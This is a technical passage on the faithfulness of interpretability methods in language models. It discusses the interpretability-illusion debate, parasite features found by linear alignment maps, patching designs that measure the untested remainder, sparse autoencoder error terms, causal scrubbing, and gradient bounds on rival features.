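Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They first argue that the test for disconnected parts also rejects the tiny network's third unit, which both groups accept as faithful. The output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1), so the third unit's direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along the connected part alone produces only 20% of the original effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

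That figure depends on scale. The connected part is shorter than one unit, so a patch along it moves the state too little. Rescaling it to length one makes the output 5, and the faithful third unit passes, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the failure worse. The diagonal also passes, because its connected part points in the same direction. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect and the third unit only 20%. The test is therefore useless in this network with or without rescaling. It can be informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer has 768 outputs and two directions can have different connected parts.

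Their more general point still holds after this correction. Earlier parts of a network produce variation in many directions, which can include directions that later parts ignore. A faithful feature will therefore usually have some disconnected part, but an analyst should worry if the effect mostly disappears when that part is removed.

They also point out that whether a feature counts as "unused" depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the first two axes of the tiny network by 45 degrees, it computes x − x + x, where the first x comes from the diagonal. The network then has three copies of its input, two of which cancel, and nothing is dormant. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the tiny network, but reply that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix the layer's neurons with the state that bypasses them, and that there is good evidence that different components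 have different functions.

The two groups also disagree about measurement. The direction that removed 46.7% of the margin between the two answers changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of patches, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They note that lowering a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% removes half of the margin without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three effects of this size together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection on the factual prompts, where each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and might do nothing more than return the other answer.

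When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, their IIA was 70% in the state after layer 8 and 4% among the feed-forward neurons. Both groups therefore locate the signal in the same place and agree that the layer's neurons carry little of it. (Geiger is a co-author of the 2024 version of the original paper.) But the choice of measure determines whether someone looking for rivals would list the direction among the neurons.

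### Parasite features

In both examples so far, one ingredient of the patch is disconnected and the other is dormant. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that neither property is necessary. This result needs only linear maps, unlike Sutter's work on unrestricted alignment maps.

A feature has an input side, which determines the value it takes, and an output side, which determines what that value does. A *discriminative direction* separates the model's states into two groups according to some property of the input. A *steering direction* changes the output in a predictable way when the experimenter moves the state far enough along it. A *parasite feature* links a discriminative direction to a steering direction during an intervention, although the two are causally independent in the model. A difference along the first then produces a movement along the second.

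The thought experiment begins with an ordinary English language model that matches verbs to subjects. We add one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model gives exactly the same outputs as the old one. An analyst then tests the absurd hypothesis that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

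As an invented example, suppose that negative positions on the model's number direction produce singular verbs and positive ones produce plural verbs. "The man" and "The woman" are both singular, so both have a number value of −0.5, and their states, written as (gender neuron, number), are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Suppose we then patch the direction at 45 degrees to both axes, replacing the value for "The man" with the value for "The woman". This adds 1 to each coordinate of "The man" and gives (0, 0.5). The number value is now positive, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are", and gender seems to control the verb.

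The model uses the steering direction in this example all the time. Real models have directions that encode gender for other purposes, such as choosing between "he" and "she", though they don't have an artificial neuron for it. Such a direction isn't disconnected, so removing the disconnected part of a parasite may leave its effect intact. Sutter and colleagues regard the illusions that Makelov and colleagues describe as a special case of parasite features.

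### When a linear map can find one

With any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate between a source input and a base input has the form

patched state = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w.

The experimenter measures how far apart the two states are along r, then moves the base state by that amount along w. In a rotation, r and w are the same direction. In a general linear map they can differ, provided that r · w = 1. The experimenter can then measure a difference in gender but change number, and the change can be larger than the measured difference.

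The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives three conditions under which such a map makes the link:

1. A steering direction exists. Beyond a threshold of +s the model gives one output, and beyond −s it gives the other.
2. A discriminative direction exists. All states in one group lie beyond +d and all states in the other beyond −d.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and

gap / spread > (max + s) / 2d.

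Here *gap* is the smallest distance between any state and a steering threshold, *spread* is the width of the wider group along the discriminative direction, and *max* is the greatest distance of any state from zero along the steering direction.

The inequality ensures that some amplification is large enough for a swap between groups to push a state past the threshold, but small enough that a swap within a group crosses no threshold. Suppose s and d are both 1, each group is at most 0.2 wide, and every state lies between −3 and −2.5 on the steering direction. Then max is 3, gap is 1.5, and any amplification between 2 and 7.5 works. At 3, a swap between groups moves the state by more than 6, which takes even a state at −3 past the threshold at +1. A swap within a group moves it by at most 0.6, which is too little to cross any threshold.

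A swap within a group doesn't change the model's output, so the output matches the algorithm's after the swap only if it already did before. For example, a model that writes "The woman … is" breaks the gender rule, and the map can't fix this for a swap between two feminine subjects. The theorem's guarantee is therefore complete only for algorithms that give the same outputs as the model when there is no intervention.

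Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, but under stricter conditions, because a rotation can't amplify. The result requires d > max + s, so in this example the groups must lie beyond ±4 instead of ±1. A group's widths along the two directions must also add up to less than twice the gap. Parasites are therefore harder to find when the class is restricted to rotations, but they can still exist.

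### Subject gender made to control the verb

To see whether real models meet these conditions, the researchers tried to make subject gender control verb number in Pythia-1B. They used maps that rotate the whole state and then stretch only two of its coordinates, and the researchers swapped one of those two. They trained each map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 other pairs. The maps had strong effects across many layers, especially in layer 4, while the effects of pure rotations were weaker and less consistent.

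The gap between the two kinds of map varied by model. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the stretched map multiplied the odds of the intended verb number by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did at least as well, multiplying the odds by about 13, compared with about 12 for the stretched map. The researchers don't know whether the rotations were finding parasites there too, but the result gives little reason to trust ordinary DAS.

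A similar result appeared for sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts described a meal or an entertainment with two adjectives and asked for the overall sentiment. The adjectives should have determined the answer, but the map controlled it through the topic, food or entertainment. On words held back from training, swapping the two topics made the intended answer 37 times more probable relative to the other answer.

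These parasites are unlikely to mislead researchers, because nobody would seriously propose that a model chooses verbs by gender. But a parasite that fits a sensible hypothesis could mislead them.

### The carry in two-digit addition

It is a sensible hypothesis that a model carries when it adds. To add 27 and 64, it might add the ones digits, record that their sum exceeds 9, and add one to the tens digit. A published benchmark for interpretability methods proposes this algorithm for Llama-3.1-8B, which answers over 99% of such problems correctly. If the model uses this algorithm, replacing the carry in "27 and 64" with the one from "18 and 11", where there is none, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

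Rotations can't align the model with this algorithm, but the stretched maps reached high accuracy, with the highest in layer 20. One possible explanation is that the model stores the carry in a form slightly too complicated for a rotation. Sutter and colleagues tested this explanation by studying the two stretched coordinates directly.

They moved the states of random test prompts to points across the plane of these coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. The resulting *landscape* shows where ordinary prompts lie and what the model does at every point. In the carry landscape, ordinary prompts form two groups along one diagonal, one with a carry and one without. Both groups lie in a region where the answer doesn't change. The regions that add or subtract 10 lie at opposite ends of the other diagonal.

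In a simplified version with invented coordinates, prompts without a carry are at (−1, 1) and prompts with a carry are at (1, −1). Copying the first coordinate from a carry prompt into a prompt without one gives (1, 1), the corner where the model adds 10. The reverse swap gives (−1, −1), where the model subtracts 10. Each swap has the predicted effect because it puts the state in a corner that neither group occupies.

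The researchers repeated the procedure for ordinary subject-verb agreement, where they expected the feature to be faithful. Before any swap, the singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, and a swap moved the state from one region to the other. The gender parasite's landscape looked like the carry landscape instead.

Sutter and colleagues emphasise that the two diagonals are at right angles in the parasitic landscapes. Stretching a plane changes its angles, so the right angle may come from the map rather than the model. Stretching doesn't change which output region a prompt lies in, so that seems safer to check.

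Next they ablated the whole plane. Accuracy on the addition problems was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the undisturbed model and 99.12% ± 0.13 when they removed random planes. The drop is slightly larger than for a random plane, but very small for a variable that should affect so many answers, since 45% of two-digit sums carry from the ones column if all digits are equally likely.

The most persuasive evidence comes from new maps that the researchers trained to make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. All nine were at least 96.6% accurate. No sensible algorithm uses the carry to add 7, so the success of the map for 10 is poor evidence that the model uses this feature to add 10.

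The experiments show that this plane is a bad candidate for where Llama-3.1-8B stores a carry, despite the accuracy of the swaps. The model may still compute a carry and store it in a non-linear form or somewhere else.

### How firm the verdict is

A feature is parasitic only if its two directions are causally independent, a term Sutter and colleagues define informally. They think two directions are generally independent if their concepts are unrelated in the training data, as a subject's gender and a verb's number are in English, or if the directions don't interact in the model, so that moving along one doesn't shift the thresholds on the other. They add that two directions can be independent without meeting either condition.

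The gender case is easy because of the first condition. The carry case can't rely on that condition, since a carry and a change of 10 are closely related concepts. The verdict there depends on the landscape, the ablation and the nine absurd variants. The ablation is open to doubt because, as the researchers acknowledge, later parts of the network may compensate for a missing plane, so the model could perform well even after losing a feature it normally uses.

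In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a toy model with known features, some of which share a line and point in opposite directions. A dictionary entry that lies along such a line matches both features if sign is ignored, but it can be active for only one of them. When the other is present, ablating the entry has exactly zero effect, yet steering along it still changes that feature's output. Bal found five such pairs. The zero correctly describes the entry's contribution on those inputs, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores the direction. These results come from one independent researcher, and mostly from a toy model, so it is unclear how often this happens in language models.

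A ranking can also be wrong when the reported feature, rather than a rival, is parasitic. Suppose an analyst reports a feature that closes 60% of the gap, and a rival closes 40%. If the reported feature is parasitic, the 60% is not evidence of what the model uses, and the rival may be more important. The reported feature therefore has to pass the same checks as its rivals.

### States outside the normal range

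A patched state combines parts of two states, and the combination may be one that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that this is common. The paper compares natural and intervened states for three methods: patching along the average difference between two groups, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. It measures the distance between two sets of states as the least total movement needed to turn one into the other. For all three methods, intervened states were farther from natural states than two samples of natural states were from each other. This happened even with simple patches that changed the model's behaviour as intended.

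The paper distinguishes harmless divergence, such as movement along directions that don't affect later layers, from *pernicious* divergence, in which the unnatural state activates pathways that are inactive in natural states. The patch in the tiny network caused pernicious divergence, because it set the second unit, which is 0 for every input, to 2.

However, distance from the normal range is a poor test for parasites, because a steering direction can be active in ordinary use. In the gender example, the patched state was (0, 0.5). The gender neuron is never 0 on ordinary inputs, but nothing depends on it. The number coordinate changed the verb, but its value is normal for a plural subject. Here the value came from the gender of a singular noun, which is abnormal, but measuring that coordinate alone would not reveal this.

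### Checking a suspected rival

If a search finds a feature with a larger effect than the reported one, the analyst can run the following checks before accepting it as a rival, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

| Check | What failure looks like | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the whole component that contains the feature | The part has a large effect and the whole has almost none, or the opposite one | Used features can cancel each other |
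| Remove the disconnected part of the direction, rescale the rest and patch again | Most of the effect disappears | A parasite built from connected directions passes |
| Ablate every direction the intervention measures or changes, together | The behaviour survives about as well as after ablating random subspaces of the same size | A backup can hide a used feature |
| Map the landscape and locate ordinary prompts in it | Both groups of prompts lie in the same output region | A plot shows only the coordinates somebody chose |
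| Retrain the map for an absurd target | The absurd version works about as well | An absurd target may fail only because it is harder to learn |
| Compare patched states with natural ones | The effect depends on values that no input produces | Harmless divergence fails, and some parasites pass |

As with non-linear maps, an intervention's success on new inputs doesn't show whether the model already used the feature or the intervention created it. Interventions on the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer and on the sentiment parasite both succeeded on new inputs.

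The pattern of failures matters more than their number. A candidate that fails only the joint ablation may have a backup, so the analyst should repeat that ablation with likely backups removed or held at their undisturbed values. If both groups of prompts also fall in one output region of the landscape, and absurd targets work equally well, the analyst has good reason to drop the candidate from the ranking at that location. The model may still use the same concept elsewhere or encode it in another form.

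## Measuring what the tested features leave over

An analyst who doesn't suspect a particular rival feature can still treat everything untested as a single block and measure its effect. Studies usually report only that a feature "recovers 90% of the effect", a figure that comes from patching that feature alone. The untested remainder could still recover more than 10%, because effects can overlap or cancel. The shares of the eight number features in Pythia-70m, for example, added up to 360%.

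### Four runs instead of one

In the earlier example of "The manager" and "The managers", we can rescale the output measure so that the undisturbed singular run scores 0 and the run with the whole plural state at the noun scores 1. The tested direction and everything else at that location can each have a singular or plural value, which gives four runs, shown here with invented results.

| Tested direction | Everything else | Score |
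|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 0 |
| plural | singular | 0.9 |
| singular | plural | 0.9 |
| plural | plural | 1.0 |

Patching everything except the tested direction recovers 90% of the effect, the same as patching the tested direction alone. Someone who patched only the tested direction would miss this.

The feature's share is 90% when measured by injection but 10% when measured by removal, because removing its plural value from the full plural state lowers the score only from 1.0 to 0.9.

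The 0.9 for everything else refutes the claim that only 10% is left. It doesn't prove that a rival exists, because it might come from one direction with an effect of 0.9 or from nine directions with effects of 0.1 each.

Overdetermination gives this pattern, but so does an output measure that levels off. Suppose the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" starts at −3, and each of the two parts adds 5.2. If the model can choose only between these two verbs, the probability of "are" is 0.05 with neither part, 0.90 with either one and over 0.99 with both. Either part alone then recovers 50% of the total effect in logits but about 90% in probabilities.

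If the scores were 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 1.0, the effects would add up. If they were 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, neither part would do much without the other, so the remainder would contain something as necessary as the tested feature. Chen and colleagues call the first pattern ADDER and the second AND, and the table above fits the pattern they call OR.

Even when the tested features recover 100% of an effect, untested features may still contribute to it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, patched a single attention head of GPT-2 small, the name mover L9H9, into a run on a sentence with different names and recovered 102% of the margin between the right and the wrong name. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' comparison, the same head ranked first by injection but only twelfth by removal.

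At a single location, the four runs cover every combination of the two parts. A circuit that spans several layers allows more runs, because the parts outside it can either respond to the patched circuit or stay at values the experimenter sets. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an online post, computes four scores for a circuit by patching either inside or outside it, to either corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one. In its toy experiment, several candidate circuits scored perfectly on sufficiency, and several scored perfectly on necessity. The other two scores, completeness and independence, both ranked the same single circuit first.

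### A small remainder can hide a large cause

Suppose the total effect is 10, the tested feature contributes 9, and the effects add exactly. The four runs give 0, 9, 1 and 10. The analyst has now also measured the remainder, which is only 10% of the total.

But that 1 may be the sum of +11 from one untested feature and −10 from another. Both have larger effects than the reported feature, so both are rivals. The run with everything else patched can't reveal them, because it patches them together.

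Splitting the remainder can. Suppose it is a finite list of parts whose effects add up. The experimenter assigns each part to one of two groups by tossing a coin, patches each group alone, and squares the difference between the two results. The average of this square over all possible splits equals the sum of the squared effects of the parts. In the example, the two features land in the same group half of the time, and the difference is 1 in size. The other half of the time they land in different groups, and the difference is 21. The average square is

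(1 + 441) / 2 = 221 = 11² + 10².

No part can have an effect larger than the square root of this sum, which is about 14.9. The experimenter therefore can't rule out a part that rivals a feature with an effect of 9, even if they haven't found one. If the remainder were ten parts with an effect of 0.1 each, its net effect would still be 1, but the limit would be about 0.3. In practice, the experimenter estimates the average from a sample of splits. The limit applies only to parts on the list, and it fails if the parts interact, as the two rocks do.

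Some attention heads in GPT-2 small have opposing effects. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attributed the model's choice of the right name to a circuit of 26 heads, including two that push toward the wrong name. They speculate that these two heads help the model hedge, which limits its loss when it is wrong. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, the margin in favor of the right name differed by 0.46 from the whole model's 3.56. With a simpler circuit that left out the two opposing heads and the backup heads, the difference was only 0.1. The simpler circuit matched the model more closely despite omitting heads with known effects, presumably because those effects largely cancel.

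### Damaging the circuit and the model together

Wang and colleagues devised a test that the simpler circuit should fail. If a circuit contains everything relevant, removing the same parts from the circuit and from the whole model should leave the two behaving alike. They call a circuit *complete* if the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every set K of parts of the circuit. F is the average margin, M is the whole model, and C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated.

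For a circuit with one feature, this test compares the four runs in two pairs. If K is empty, it compares the tested feature alone with the full state, and the score is |0.9 − 1.0| = 0.1. If K is the feature itself, it compares the run with neither part to the run with everything except the feature, and the score is |0 − 0.9| = 0.9. The circuit looks nearly perfect in the first comparison, but the second shows that the rest of the model does almost as well without it.

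A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They chose heads at random, removed whole classes of heads with the same function, and searched greedily for the set with the highest score. The random sets and whole classes gave small scores for the full circuit and showed that the simpler one was incomplete. The greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's margin. Both circuits failed about equally badly on this search. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes and usually had no clear interpretation, so the researchers knew that the circuit was incomplete but not what was missing.

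A circuit can also pass the test when features outside it have large effects. In the example with effects of 9, +11 and −10, the incompleteness score is |9 − 10| = 1 if K is empty and |0 − 1| = 1 if K is the tested feature. These are the only choices of K, because the test removes only parts of the circuit, so the effects of +11 and −10 cancel in both cases. To find them, the experimenter also has to remove parts of the remainder.

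The test also covers only part of the network, because Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads. Their "circuit alone" always included all the feed-forward layers. Removing any one of these layers except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. The task therefore depends on something in those later layers, taken together, that no incompleteness score for a set of heads measures.

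The score also depends on the kind of ablation. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, another online post, gives the example of a part that has the same nonzero value on every input in the task. If a circuit omits this part, setting it to zero is likely to give the circuit a very bad score, while replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing and gives a very good score. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes what varies between those sentences and keeps what is constant, such as their grammatical structure.

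### Scrambling everything an explanation calls irrelevant

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a method for testing a whole explanation at once. Suppose the explanation is that the verb depends only on the subject's number, which the model stores along one direction at the noun. For the input "The manager", the experimenter replaces the value along that direction with the value from another singular input, such as "The dog", and replaces everything else at the noun with values from an input chosen at random. If the explanation has several steps, the experimenter does this for each one, working back from the output toward the input. If the explanation is right, none of these changes should affect average performance.

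The untested remainder is therefore scrambled, along with any differences within the tested feature that the explanation ignores. All the values come from real inputs because, as Redwood Research argues, zeros and averages can put the model into unnatural states and affect its performance unpredictably.

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether the parentheses in a sequence are balanced. An explanation scored 100% if the model's loss (its average error) stayed at its normal level, and 0% if the loss rose to the level it reaches when the correct answers are shuffled. One explanation of which heads matter and what some of them depend on scored 84%, and another with different details scored 88%. Combining both sets of details lowered the score to 72%, because a more specific explanation permits more replacements and so has more ways to fail.

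The second case was *induction*, in which a model that has seen B follow A earlier in a text predicts B the next time A occurs. The standard account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of performance. When the researchers allowed for further routes, including one that compares the last three tokens instead of just one, the figure rose to 86%, so the low score was a correct sign that the standard account left out a good deal.

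A high score is harder to interpret. Redwood Research warns that an explanation may score well because it leaves out parts that suppress the behaviour. Suppose a heuristic contributes +10, a second mechanism +4 and an inhibitor −4. The total is +10, so an explanation that includes only the heuristic recovers 100% of it, even though the second mechanism is 40% as strong as the heuristic.

Average performance can hide a worse error. Suppose a model matches the verb to the most recent noun, continuing "The key next to the cabinets" with "are". If the two nouns vary independently in number, the model is right half the time. An analyst wrongly claims that it uses the subject. To test this claim, an experimenter keeps the subject's number and replaces the other noun with one from a random sentence. The model still follows the other noun and is right half the time, so the false explanation passes.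 Comparing its answers before and after the replacement for each sentence would reveal the mistake, because about half of them change.

The method also can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, or make a replacement when the data contains no suitable input.

As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes an adversary, a second analyst who may add anything to the explanation and tries to change its score as much as possible. In the example with effects of 9, +11 and −10, the original explanation includes only the feature with effect 9. Adding the +11 feature gives 20, and adding the −10 feature gives −1, both far from the model's 10. But the adversary has to find one of these two features, and a failed search doesn't rule out that such features exist.

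One of the post's authors later wrote that few researchers had built on the method, partly because it makes their explanations look bad, which he thought they deserved. He had come to doubt that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than toy models. A commenter partly agreed but pointed out that the method had worked fairly well on toy models, where an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic had held up. One of the researchers also regretted having thought they knew how to interpret the scores. If the people who devised the measure are unsure what a score of 86% means, it would be unwise to assume that everything else accounts for the other 14%.

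### The error term of a dictionary

Testing every entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary still leaves part of the model's internal state untested, because the entries only approximate that state. The difference between the state and its reconstruction is the *error term*. It is a vector at the same location, and the rest of the model can use it like any other part of the state.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from dictionary entries and included the error terms as separate parts, so that the decomposition left nothing out. In Pythia-70m, the errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the states.

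The error can account for little of the variance in a state and still have a large effect on the output. Suppose a feature accounts for 49% of the variance and the error for 2%. If the total variance is 100, the feature typically varies by √49 = 7 and the error by √2 ≈ 1.4. If the later layers multiply the feature by 1 and the error by 10, the feature moves the output by 7 and the error moves it by about 14.

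Marks and colleagues tested the error terms directly on subject-verb agreement. Circuits with fewer than 100 parts explained most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But when the researchers removed the error terms of the main internal state (the running total that every layer adds to), the model performed much worse, and adding more dictionary entries didn't make up for it. Removing the error terms of attention and feed-forward outputs did less damage.

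They also ran the model with everything except the circuit. Removing just a few of the most important dictionary entries eliminated the behaviour, even with all the error terms in place. So the error terms can't produce agreement by themselves, although the model needs them. This is the AND pattern. It rules out an error term that is sufficient alone, but not one that is as necessary as the reported entries.

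The circuits that people read are smaller. Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for one sentence type until 86 parts remained, to keep the labelling manageable. This circuit recovered 21% of the behaviour. It still suggested a sensible algorithm, in which the model detects the subject's number and carries it past the intervening clause, but the other 79% of the behaviour depended on parts outside the circuit.

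### Averages over easy and hard sentences

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an online post with preliminary results, repeats the agreement experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model. (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder.) It uses the same score for a circuit,

(circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing),

where each term is the average preference for the right verb and "nothing" means that every part is ablated. A circuit of about 1,000 parts scored 0.833 on average.

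Sentences with small denominators inflated the average. If the model barely prefers the right verb, the denominator is close to zero and the score can be very large. For instance, if "nothing" scores 0, the whole model 0.2 and the circuit 1.0, the result is 500%. When only the sentences on which the model was confident were kept, about a third of the original 50,538, the average fell to 0.526. Most of these scores were either high or close to zero, so the circuit worked well for about half the sentences and failed almost completely for the rest. Where the circuit fails, the remainder must contain something important, even if the average is high.

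The post also reports that ablating the errors of the main internal state in Gemma destroyed performance, as in Pythia, but that restoring a narrow group of dictionary entries in the later middle layers undid the damage completely. The errors therefore seem to affect the verb through features that the dictionary contains. In the published circuit for this model, the most influential error term, in layer 17, feeds directly into an entry for plural subjects in layer 18.

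An analyst at layer 18 would find a well-labelled feature with a large effect. But part of that feature's cause is in the previous layer's error, which no dictionary entry represents. The researchers suggest that the model may build some features gradually over several layers, so that a dictionary for a single layer misses the intermediate stages. They did not test this.

### Whether a larger dictionary would remove the error

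*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what the error consists of, using dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The paper fits a matrix to predict the error from the original state, then tests it on states not used for fitting. The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the dictionary. This suggests that the dictionaries miss much of what lies in certain subspaces, and an undiscovered linear feature could well be in one of them.

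In the middle layers, at a given sparsity, the predictable part shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues infer that larger dictionaries will keep finding new features in the predictable part but may never eliminate the rest. They are extrapolating from the dictionaries that existed then, and in other layers the unpredictable part did shrink somewhat. They also trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well, and its entries were slightly harder to interpret, so the unpredictable part probably contains fewer of the simple features that the original dictionary missed.

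Restoring either part to the model's reconstructed states improved next-token prediction roughly in proportion to the part's size, so neither part has an outsized effect on ordinary text. An earlier study found that reconstruction errors harm predictions more than random changes of the same size, but follow-up work found no difference when the random changes pointed from one real state toward another.

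These figures are averages over all kinds of text. The error wasn't spread evenly, since larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. A behaviour that depends on those tokens could depend heavily on the error.

More recent figures vary widely with the method. Munigety trained a dictionary for GPT-2 small that explained 99.7% of the variance in states at the final token of the sentences about giving. The fifteen entries that responded to particular names explained only 31%, and other entries, which didn't look relevant, explained almost all the rest. The model still chose the right name 98% of the time after Munigety ablated all fifteen. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers a small model and a narrow task.

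*Natural language autoencoders* are a newer alternative to dictionaries. One language model describes an internal state in words, and a second reconstructs the state from the description. According to Munigety, their developers report that the reconstructions explain 60 to 80% of the variance in large models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which leaves 20 to 40% unexplained. The descriptions also contain false claims about the input, at a rate that doesn't fall with further training.

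### Graphs that match the model by construction

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace a model's answer to a single prompt through a network of labelled features, which they call an *attribution graph*. They first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, built from sparse features that can each contribute to all later layers. In an 18-layer model, the largest substitute led to the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (They chose prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the test excluded the easiest cases.)

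To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that correct the substitute at every layer, and they hold the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, at their original values. The substitute's output then matches the original model's exactly. The error terms would produce this match however poor the features were, so it is not evidence that the graph is complete. The researchers therefore also change features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph. The effects generally agreed, with some deviations.

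An error term has outgoing connections in the graph but no incoming ones, so a reader can see what it affects but not what produced it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that error terms often account for a non-trivial share of the causal influence in such graphs, especially for complex or rare prompts.

Fixing the attention patterns hides another part of the remainder. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a clear path to the answer, while "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph holds fixed. A small effect in the graph is therefore weak evidence that a feature is unimportant.

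Analysts then prune the graph to make it readable, which typically removes nine tenths of its parts and a fifth of the behaviour it explains. They can restore and test the pruned features individually because the full graph lists them, but the error terms and the choice of attention patterns need new experiments.

At a single location, an analyst with a dictionary can separate these sources by extending the four-run design. The state has three parts: the reported entry, all the other entries, and the error. Each part can take its value from either input, which makes eight runs. If the other entries have a large effect, the analyst can split them into smaller groups to look for the cause. The error has no listed parts to split, and two large effects within it could still cancel each other out.

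## Bounds that cover a whole class of features

An analyst who wants to rule out all rival features in a dictionary's error term, or among all the directions in an internal state, needs one result that covers the whole class, including features nobody has thought of.

To cover a whole class of features, a result has to give an upper bound on the largest effect in the class, and most methods give only a lower bound. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) computed both bounds for a related quantity, the largest error that a dictionary for GPT-2 makes when someone replaces words in the input with synonyms. They got the lower bound by searching for replacements that cause a large error, since the maximum is at least as big as the worst error they found. They got the upper bound from a verifier, a program that computes with whole ranges of values at once, by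 proving that the error stays below a certain size throughout the region that such replacements span at each layer. A search for rival features gives only a lower bound, however long it runs.

### The steepest direction

For very small changes, calculus gives a ceiling for all directions at a location. The gradient g is a vector with one entry for each number in the internal state. Each entry is the rate at which the output measure changes as that number changes. Moving the state a small distance s along a direction v of length one changes the measure by about

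s (g · v) = s |g| cos θ,

where |g| is the length of g and θ is the angle between g and v. A cosine never exceeds 1, so no direction has an effect above |g| per unit of distance. Computing g costs about as much as a few ordinary runs, and the ceiling applies to every direction, whether or not a dictionary lists it.

Suppose |g| is 5 and the reported direction has an effect of 3. By Pythagoras, the part of g at right angles to that direction has length √(25 − 9) = 4. A direction along this part has an effect of 4, which is larger than the reported direction's effect. To rule out every direction at right angles with an equal or larger effect, the reported direction must account for more than half of g's squared length, so its cosine with g must exceed √0.5, or about 0.707. With |g| = 5, its effect must exceed about 3.54.

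Rivals at smaller angles to the reported direction are harder to exclude. If two directions count as different when their cosine is below c, the reported direction's cosine with g must be above √((1 + c)/2) to exclude every rival. At the common matching threshold of c = 0.7, it must be above 0.92, which corresponds to an effect above 4.6 in the example.

These figures compare steps of equal length, but a patch moves the state by however much two inputs differ along the direction. If Δ is the difference between their states, the small-change estimate of the patch's effect is (g · v)(Δ · v). Its largest value over all directions is

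(|g| |Δ| + g · Δ) / 2.

If |g| = 5, |Δ| = 2 and g · Δ = 6, replacing the whole state has an estimated effect of 6, but patching along the direction halfway between g and Δ has an estimated effect of 8. Patching along this direction turns a difference along Δ into movement along g, much as a parasite feature does, so the direction with the largest estimated effect in the class may not be a feature the model uses.

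The ceiling covers only one location in the network. It also holds for only one input, because the gradient changes from input to input. To bound the average effect of a fixed step over several inputs, the analyst can average the gradients and take the length of the result.

The restriction to small changes is more serious. In the two-rocks model, y = min(1, a + b), the gradient is zero when both features are on. The ceiling is therefore zero for every direction, yet ablating both features lowers the output from 1 to 0.

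Bounding the effect of larger changes requires a number K, called a Lipschitz constant, such that moving any state by a distance s changes the output by at most Ks. Multiplying the constants of individual layers gives a valid K for the whole stack, but the product grows quickly. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give 3^10, or about 59,000. The smallest valid K may be far lower, but this method can't find it.

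### What a failed search leaves open

Distributed alignment search searches a continuum of rotations but evaluates only those along its path. A high final score shows that the class contains a rotation at least that good. Even if the final score is low, the search may have missed a good rotation.

Sutter and colleagues ran into this gap when they failed to find a map for the algorithm that copies the first object. A search that follows small improvements can't find a strong candidate if nothing along its path leads there. Restarting from other rotations makes a miss less likely but never turns the best score into a ceiling. (For unrestricted non-linear maps no useful ceiling is possible, since some contrived feature always has the largest possible effect.)

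DAS also optimizes for agreement with an algorithm, not for the largest effect. A direction can move the logits further than the reported feature and still score poorly if it moves them in a way the algorithm doesn't predict. To find rival features, an analyst should therefore search for the largest change in the output measure and keep the search away from the reported direction.

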